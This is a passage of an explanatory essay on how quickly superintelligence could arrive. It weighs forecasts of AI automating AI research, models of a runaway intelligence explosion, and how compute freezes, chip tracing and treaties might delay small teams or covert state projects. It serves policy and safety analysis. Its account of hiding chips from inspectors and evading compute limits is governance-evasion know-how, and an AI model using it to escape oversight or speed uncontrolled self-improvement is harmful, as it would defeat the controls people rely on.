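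The brain gives Byrnes some support, because it shows that evolution found a learner that works without a data centre. It is unclear how many refinements evolution needed. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution can only keep changes that are useful on their own, so the brain's method is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps twenty, each of which made animals a little cleverer. On this view, engineers who had found only some of them might have a mediocre or very expensive AI for years. Another reader disagrees, because engineers needn't rediscover the parts in the order evolution found them. Somebody who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually. Both arguments are plausible, and neither reader can say which fits the brain better.

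### The first version would probably be expensive

It may be impossible to discover a method using one machine, even if the method eventually works on one. This is the main argument in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He expects the first useful version of a new method to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. He also expects people with large clusters to get it working first, by using far more computing power.

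His figures allow a rough estimate of this lag. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a method a thousand times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶. That costs about $590 million at October's prices, which is too much for any small team but affordable for a frontier company. If methods then improved threefold a year and chips improved at their usual rate, a team with $100 million would catch up in about 15 months and one with $10 million in about three years. So even if a new paradigm were this expensive at first, a small team would be only a few years behind, provided that the method became public.

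Greenblatt also doubts that AI would pass through the human range as quickly as Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero implies. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from decent amateur to world champion level. He estimates from the published training curves of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. This is a good reason to expect a slower jump, but a weaker reason to expect an expensive one, because 300 times Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP is 6 × 10²⁴, which would cost about $12 million.

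Another reader objects that a gaming card doesn't have enough memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If a machine needs one byte for each, it needs 100,000 gigabytes, and a top gaming card has 32. Byrnes's single card therefore looks very unlikely to be enough, unless a program can do the same job with several thousand times fewer numbers. But 1,250 H100s could hold all 100,000 gigabytes, and renting them for two weeks would cost about $1.2 million. Training needs several times more memory than that for its intermediate results, so the real cost would be higher, but still within the budget of a well-funded small team.

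Researchers could also combine an early brain-like method with language models. Greenblatt expects them to, because even a partly developed method might be worth selling when paired with a good imitator of human text. The public would then see the new paradigm coming. Byrnes suspects that the imitator would only hinder understanding, since a clever person who hears something baffling asks what it means instead of repeating it. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no way to check, but commercial pressure makes it likely that people will at least try.

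### Sudden jump or gradual climb?

Much of this repeats an older dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center. They debated it at length in 2021. Yudkowsky expects that AI could go from modest economic importance to overwhelming power very quickly. His favourite evidence is human evolution. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet only humans have been to the Moon.

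Christiano replies that evolution didn't select animals for the ability to build rockets, so useful abilities could remain undeveloped until they appeared as a by-product of something else. Companies, however, are constantly trying to make AI useful. They will sell a poor version of any important ability before anyone has a good one, and those sales will bring in money and competitors. He therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes over twenty years. Yudkowsky used to expect superintelligence to come from a small group rather than a large industry, which Christiano considers improbable.

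Byrnes mostly sides with Yudkowsky, though for a different reason. Yudkowsky has emphasized AI systems that improve their own design. Byrnes thinks the jump would happen without that, because an AI good enough to do first-rate AI research would already have the general competence that matters. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction is much like superintelligence, and physicists in several countries were working on it within weeks of the discovery of fission.

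Events since 2021 have mostly matched Christiano's expectations. Language models were useful, and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them, long before anyone had a superintelligence. Greenblatt counts this investment as evidence of about two to one for a gradual climb, which should noticeably shift an undecided person's view but barely change a confident person's. Yudkowsky made the better forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. Progress was faster than Christiano had expected, but it came from two of the largest developers.

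We can't infer much from this about a method that doesn't yet exist. Byrnes also expects language models to improve steadily until something replaces them. The record suggests that important technologies usually arrive in stages, and Christiano's argument about incentives explains why. A sudden jump is therefore unlikely but possible.

Greenblatt is a well-informed critic of the basement scenario, but he doesn't treat it as absurd. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. This estimate excludes worlds in which the larger groups are holding back, for example because of regulation, and its two-week limit is much stricter than Byrnes's two years. He gives a broader kind of surprise, a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary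 progress, a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance at any time before extreme superintelligence. These are personal judgements, and he calls the 3% unstable.

### Who is looking for another method?

Several laboratories now work on alternatives to ordinary language models, and some have raised far more money than a small team has.

| Laboratory | Approach | Known funding |
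|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | undisclosed | about $3 billion by 2025 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | learning by trial and error instead of from human text | reportedly $1.1 billion, 2026 |
| AMI Labs | models of the world that learn from video and other sensor data | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | learning from much less data | $180 million, January 2026 |
| Keen Technologies | agents that learn continuously by trial and error | $20 million, 2022 |
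| Thousand Brains Project | software based on a theory of the cortex | grants, partly from the Gates Foundation |

LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that fixing this will take new ideas more than bigger clusters. His company had about 20 employees in early 2025, which made it a small team by headcount, but its budget was thirty times that of the richest small team as defined here. Of these companies, Keen Technologies, founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack, fits the definition best. Carmack has said that the program for a human-level AI will probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write.

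Investors put about a billion dollars each into AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence before either had a product, so a new approach doesn't have to outdo language models to get funding. This supports the reply that a promising method would attract rich backers first. But most of that money goes to famous people. Byrnes is more worried about obscure researchers, and investors could easily miss one of them, just as nearly everyone in computer vision overlooked neural networks before 2012.

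Rich laboratories would also have to keep the method secret to delay small teams. Safe Superintelligence publishes almost nothing, but LeCun has said that AMI Labs will publish research and release much of its code, and the Thousand Brains Project already develops its software in the open. LeCun sees little danger in publishing because he expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, after many separate advances, and rejects the idea that somebody will discover its secret and switch it on. If he is right about language models but a single advance turns out to be enough, a published paper could give small teams the method within days of its discovery.

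## How soon could anyone build a superintelligence, and would automated research help small teams follow?

A small team that plans to copy a published method or download someone else's model has to wait until there is one worth copying, so its timeline depends partly on how soon the leading developers succeed. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for those developers years earlier, mostly because of one report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

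### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which CBS News credited with a range of 1 to 10 years in September, published new estimates on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This roughly means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, which would have to be far better than the experts.

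Paul Christiano, who defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2021, is now nearly as worried as Yudkowsky. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), a Japanese news item, reports that he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its present pace. Part of his evidence is that AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month. In his November lectures (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he expects AI to automate AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics. Mathematics is a weak comparison, because a mathematician can check a proof without experiments, but an AI researcher usually has to train a model to see whether an idea works.

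Other close observers are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the people who make these forecasts are a small community, and that even among them, most think the extreme risks are a few years away.

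Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and Christiano assumes something similar for his figure. They all want the companies to slow down. If the companies do, superintelligence could arrive much later without proving either forecast wrong.

### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and a stronger kind that must also assemble a model car, and its users expect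 the stronger kind years later.

The AI Futures Project has kept its definitions fairly stable, so changes in wording can't explain why its forecast dates have moved so much. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made few changes in August. After the report on Anthropic came out, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

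People who follow the evidence closely and agree on what they are predicting can still differ by three to five years on the date because they disagree about whether AI speeds up AI research. A forecast that has moved that far in both directions within a year is unlikely to be accurate to within a year or two.

The November update uses several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and most of the resulting dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. Nearly all the methods rely on figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the speed-up that the group now infers from the report had less than a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive settings. Either the model or the measurement is badly wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly assume it is the model.

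### How much is AI speeding up research now?

The measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and the risks they pose. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and seeing test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly AI that assists people rather than working alone.

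This speed-up surprised even well-informed people. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders can therefore check that scores rose faster, but they have to trust METR's explanation of why.

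If the estimate is right, AI must be making individual researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors, now works at METR but had no part in the report.) Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiment compute. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute:

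speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra experiment compute, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Anthropic's own staff report an even larger effect. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. The answers fit Cotra's calculation, but she chose its assumptions partly by judgement, and other reasonable assumptions would give a quite different number.

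Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The rating rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from these ratings and project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading work under supervision is very different from deciding what the company should work on.

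Results from outside Anthropic are less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the resulting research in both cases. Two cases is a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please on a question they have already answered. But the result matches what METR heard at Anthropic, where people do most of the research with AI help and fully autonomous contributions are still minor.

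Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time got longer between June and October, but far more slowly than the popular forecasts implied. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. A more troubling possibility for the forecasters is that progress has sped up on tests but not on messy real work. METR's index couldn't distinguish progress on tests from progress on real work.

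### Could the process feed on itself?

The short forecasts depend on a feedback loop. Better training methods produce more capable AI, which does more of the research and finds the next improvements sooner. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to model how automated research would speed up software progress. The model starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. It replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32,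 with a median of 8.

Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating because each doubling of efficiency supplies more than enough extra AI labour to produce the next one; below 1, the initial burst fades. Forethought's estimates of *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers, which involve a good deal of guesswork.

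We haven't yet reached that model's starting point. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the automated research loop was not yet self-sustaining. The doubling that METR reports is consistent with this, because people still direct the work and companies keep adding chips.

### Would a fixed stock of chips stop it?

The main objection to a runaway loop is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. Beyond some point, more or cleverer researchers would only wait in a longer queue. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

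speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress can be at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as today, even with unlimited labour.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
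| −0.15 | about 100 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | no maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that a loop without new chips would die out before making software ten times more efficient.

Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide. The economists observed businesses whose ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, while a runaway loop would change it by factors of thousands. Their data cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. An AI developer can also often learn from small models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test its ideas on tiny washing machines. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Forethought finds it implausible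 that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress no more than sixfold, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but it is weaker if most of the gains depended on ever larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests.

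The paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how easily compute and research staff can replace each other in AI research, based on how the mix of the two changes with their relative prices. In its basic model they replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. When the model assumes that useful experiments must grow in size with the largest models, they replace each other poorly and the loop stalls. The data don't show which version is right, so it also remains uncertain how far a small team could get without a large cluster.

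Besides the supply of chips, the difficulty of working in parallel may also limit automated research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research effort depends on the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. A million AI researchers would achieve little if most of them duplicated one another's work. Companies are developing software to manage teams of agents, so this limit will rise, but it may rise more slowly than the number of agents.

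Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. It expects a shortage of chips to matter little at first but a great deal later. That seems reasonable, though the evidence is weak. It implies that a company's AI could get well past human level before the shortage stopped further progress.

### What a small team could do with AI researchers

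Automation makes research labour cheap. At GLM-5.2's price, $1 million buys two trillion tokens, which would let a small team run more AI agents than it could ever hire people. The agents would still need compute to run experiments that test their ideas.

With the AI Futures Model's parameters, ten times the experiment compute increases research effort about 2.5 times, while 100 times the parallel coding labour only about doubles it. Labour adds so little partly because people or agents working at the same time get in one another's way. The model treats a hundred of them as equivalent to one working ten times as fast, who would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

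Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and spends $5 billion a year on research computing, about what OpenAI spent in 2024, while a small team has 20 people and spends $5 million. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies research effort by 2.5, so the company's thousandfold advantage in compute gives it about 16 times the team's research effort. Having a hundred times as many people doubles that to about 31.

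| Situation | Company's research effort compared with the team's |
|---|---|
| Neither uses AI agents | 31 times |
| Only the team uses agents, for 100 times the labour | 16 times |
| Both use agents, for 100 times the labour | 31 times |
| Both use agents, and the company gets ten times the compute | 78 times |

Agents would halve the gap between the team and the company if only the team had them, which is unlikely. If both have them, the gap returns to its original size, then grows as the company buys more chips. The calculation assumes that the model's multiples hold even for a team with very little compute. In the model's full formula, labour adds less when compute is scarce, so the true gaps would be somewhat larger.

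The answer depends heavily on how much compute speeds up research. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If that held for each further tenfold cut, a team with a thousandth of the compute would work at about a fifth of the speed, and the company's advantage from compute would be a little under 5 times instead of 16. Researchers can probably judge fairly well how they would work with a tenth of their usual compute, but their guess is weaker evidence about a thousandth.

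Agents might help a small team more by supplying judgement than by writing code. Much of a researcher's value comes from choosing the right experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste. The AI Futures Model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher makes 3.7 times as much progress as a typical researcher from the same amount of experimentation. If a publicly available model had equally good taste, a team of ordinary engineers could make up to 3.7 times as much progress from its experiments, while frontier companies would gain much less because they already employ many of the best researchers. For a team with almost no compute for experiments, better taste would help more than hundreds of extra coders.

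### When would automation narrow the gap?

Automated research widens the gap between leading companies and small teams as long as the best AI models for research are private. Anthropic's staff rated an internal model, unavailable to outsiders, at 12 times, and a few months earlier they had rated Claude Mythos 5 about half as high. Even if both numbers are inflated, a team that relies on public models gets less help than the company does. Faster progress also makes any delay matter more. If the best models improve twice as fast, a model four months behind is as far behind in ability as one eight months behind used to be.

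A small team is also unlikely to run the full loop of automated research by itself. In Forethought's example, a company that has automated its research runs 30,000 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 900,000 systems at human speed. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, $10 million would pay to run about 160 human-level systems at human speed for a year, with nothing left for experiments. Cheaper models exist, but none can yet do the research without people.

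The gap narrows if the results of automated research leave the company. Cotra's calculation suggests that methods may now be improving two to three times as fast as before. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 9 to 27 a year, instead of 3. The $10 million team's wait for 10²⁸ FLOP would shrink from 5.3 years to between two and three years, if the team can use the new methods and they work in small training runs.

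A runaway loop would have a stronger effect. Forethought equates three years of ordinary AI progress with a thousandfold rise in effective compute. If that rise came from software alone, an ability that used to take 10²⁸ FLOP would take 10²⁵, which costs about $20 million at October's prices. The company would be far ahead by then, but the abilities it had a year earlier would be within reach of a small team that knew how the company had achieved them. If the company's lead came from buying more chips instead, the team would gain nothing from it.

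Companies understand the value of this knowledge. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the deletions from METR's report partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. Lifland and colleagues doubt that such knowledge will stay secret, and think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future. A small team would more likely have to wait for a leak or a published paper, or use its own agents to rediscover the method with a thousandth of the compute.

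Automation would also favour small teams that kept working through an industry-wide pause. Their agents would still run on downloaded models, so the teams could make slow progress while the leading developers made none. How much progress they made would depend on whether the pause also limited the chips they could rent and the methods other people published.

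## How long could restrictions on AI development keep it out of reach?

A small team can wait for a frontier company to solve the hard problems and then copy its solutions. If governments stop the company before it has solved them all, the team must solve the rest itself or wait for somebody else to do so, openly or in secret.

But stopping the leading developers does little to stop costs from falling. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for five years but leave research and chip-making alone. If methods keep improving threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, an ability that takes $1 billion of computing today will take less than $800,000 by the end of the ban. The team would still have to work out how to get from that ability to superintelligence, but it could afford a lot of trial and error. A lasting restriction has to slow the fall in costs as well.

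Restrictions also have to cover every country that could take the lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more hopeful about acting alone. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he argues that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow them too. Both views could be right, because Chinese companies could catch up by copying American work, but copying alone wouldn't take them further. How quickly they would advance after catching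 up is very uncertain.

### Plan A and its covert project

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how a long restriction might work. It presents this proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

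The two governments first take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres, which their owners could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars.

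Development continues inside the monitored data centres, under a limit on AI ability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts and spend years trying to make more capable AI safe. Plan A is designed so that, up to that level, most progress comes from adding chips instead of improving methods, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a method can spread to anyone who reads about it.

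In one branch of the scenario, China cheats on the deal by hiding computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips and working on superintelligence in secret. The covert project reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, about fourteen years after the deal takes full effect in 2030.

One reader was baffled that a government would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. Without a deal, the leaders in the scenario would have needed only about one more year, and Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project replied that the covert project has far too few chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

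The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Under the AI Futures Model's rule for experiment compute, a project with a 200th of the leaders' compute would work at about an eighth of their speed. It would need about eight years to do one year of their work, or longer if their compute would have grown during that year. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed at a smaller slowdown, which implies that the same work would take a little over three years.

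The size of the project is also uncertain. If 1.5% of 200 million chips stayed untraced, a government could have up to 3 million, six times the number in the story, and the eight years would shrink to about four. In its more detailed modelling, the AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. According to Timewell (2026), a Japanese website, the scenario and its supplements were still being corrected in late September, so these figures may change again.

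One reader of the scenario points out that most AI chips wear out after about five years of heavy use, and that a covert project couldn't easily replace them. The same reader estimates a more than 70% chance that spies would find the project. These further obstacles make ten years a defensible estimate, but a government that hid more chips and was good at research might need only five.

### A small team would have far fewer chips

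All these estimates are for a government. At the mid-2025 price of $30,000 each, 500,000 H100s would cost $15 billion, or 150 times the total budget of the richest small team. A government also has its own power stations and intelligence service, and it can order researchers to take part. A small team has to break the law in a country whose police are looking for such teams.

The two rules about compute and research speed give a rough idea of the difference, based on the number of chips each team could buy with its entire budget.

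| | Chips | Time for what takes the covert project 10 years: AI Futures Model | The same, by the researchers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | 500,000 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Team with $100 million | 3,300 | 70 years | 30 years |
| Team with $10 million | 330 | 180 years | 50 years |

These times assume that the team never gets more chips and that nobody else makes any progress it can use. If chips or other people's progress leak past the restriction, the waits will be shorter. The estimates also apply the rules well beyond the range that anyone has tested. Still, if a restriction can hold off a government for ten years, it can probably hold off a small team for several decades, provided the team has to do the work itself.

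Inspectors would find it much harder to notice the small team, though. Its 3,300 chips would be one in 60,000 of the scenario's total, and the untraced 1.5% could supply about 900 such teams, so tracing chips wouldn't reliably catch one. The world is protected from such a team because 3,300 chips aren't enough to build a superintelligence, but this protection weakens every time somebody publishes a better method.

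Plan A has a weakness here because it makes companies publish their methods, which the small team could copy up to the level of top human experts. The monitored companies, however, reach that level with far more chips than the team could get. The authors hope that companies will invest less in new methods if competitors can read about them immediately. But a podcast host who interviewed Romeo Dean, one of the authors, reports that Dean now thinks transparency alone won't slow research enough, and that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

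Some readers want the opposite policy. One proposes that governments treat advanced AI research like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading it. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech are bad in general and would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe, but that it might accept them if the political will existed. Another reader worries that people could use the published techniques to improve open-weight models already in circulation. This seems the most serious objection with regard to small teams, because they might be able to apply each improvement cheaply to models they had already downloaded.

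### What happens if computing power stops growing?

A simpler policy would stop the growth of computing power without restricting research. A member of the AI Futures Project tested this in the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings. The model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading company (the "automated coder") and how long superintelligence will take after that. Two runs froze the compute available for training and experiments, with the freezes starting two years apart.

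| Growth in compute stops | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 2031 |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 2035 |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | after 2044 |

In the model, freezing compute in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while freezing it in 2029 delays it by only one. A freeze stops companies from adding chips but leaves them the chips they have, so a later freeze leaves them with more. Experiment compute now grows about threefold a year, slowing to about twofold by 2030 in the model, so researchers have six to nine times as much in 2029 as in 2027. By 2029 they have most of the computing power they need, and the automated coder would be only 1.2 years away without a freeze. In 2027 they still have three years of normal progress to make, with far fewer chips.

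The effect of a freeze also builds up slowly. On the first day, researchers can run as many experiments as they could the day before. A year later they have perhaps a third of the compute they would otherwise have, and the shortfall keeps growing. By the modeller's rough calculation, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute, so progress in methods gradually slows towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half over the first twelve years. The freeze also removes the gains from larger training runs, which normally supply about half of all progress. Together, the two losses reduce the pace to about a quarter of normal, so progress that would normally take three years takes twelve.

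A freeze in 2027 may cause less delay than the model suggests, because the runs assumed that the automated coder would arrive in 2030, and the forecasters behind the model have since moved their dates years earlier. If they are right, the 2029 run better reflects what a freeze in 2027 would do, which is delay the automated coder by about a year and superintelligence by perhaps four. The model also relies on a lot of guesswork, so the comparison between the runs is more useful than any date in them.

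A small team would take longer than the runs indicate, because the runs describe an industry that keeps all its chips and continues to work in the open. Once the industry succeeded, however, a small team would lag behind it by less time than without a freeze, because the leaders' compute advantage would have stopped growing.

### A treaty that stops research too

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think limiting computing power isn't enough. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that halts the development of more capable general AI until people know how to make superintelligence safe. They expect this could take decades.

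The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

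These limits are strict enough to affect small teams directly. At October's prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, which even a small team with a modest budget can afford. The largest cluster allowed outside the monitored facilities would take about five years to perform that many operations. Cheaper chips wouldn't change this, because the limit is on computing capacity, not spending.

The treaty's limits are low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. Several capable models were trained with compute only just above the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. As methods improve, a run below the limit will produce a better model than either. If an ability needs 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods and the requirement falls threefold a year, the requirement drops below the limit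 after about eight years. This would take about 17 years at half the present pace of research, 34 at a quarter, and 84 at a tenth. A fixed limit on training can therefore keep an ability out of reach for many decades only if research nearly stops.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research that leads towards superintelligence, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main reason is that the compute needed is steadily falling, which would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. They also point to sudden improvements. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. Governments could see a steady decline coming and tighten the limits in time, but they might get no warning of a jump.

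They also worry about a new kind of AI that could need far less compute than today's models. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is only just above the level where monitoring begins and which 16 H100s could perform in about five weeks. If he is right, the limits on chips offer almost no protection, and preventing such a system depends on nobody discovering the method or telling others about it.

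Inspectors might be able to enforce a ban on research by monitoring the people capable of doing it. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. That seems plausible for researchers at well-known companies, but less so for the obscure academics Byrnes has in mind. The number of people to track could also grow if AI models learn to do the research themselves.

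Timing matters for this treaty as much as for a freeze. It focuses on training, so governments would have to adopt it before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they would also have to control who runs it, which takes much more intrusive measures. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now but could become inadequate as AI advances. They concede that the political will doesn't exist.

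### Estimates of how long a halt could last

Estimates of the delay a restriction could cause range from a few years to more than a century. Most of this spread comes from disagreement about what governments would restrict and how much progress depends on chips.

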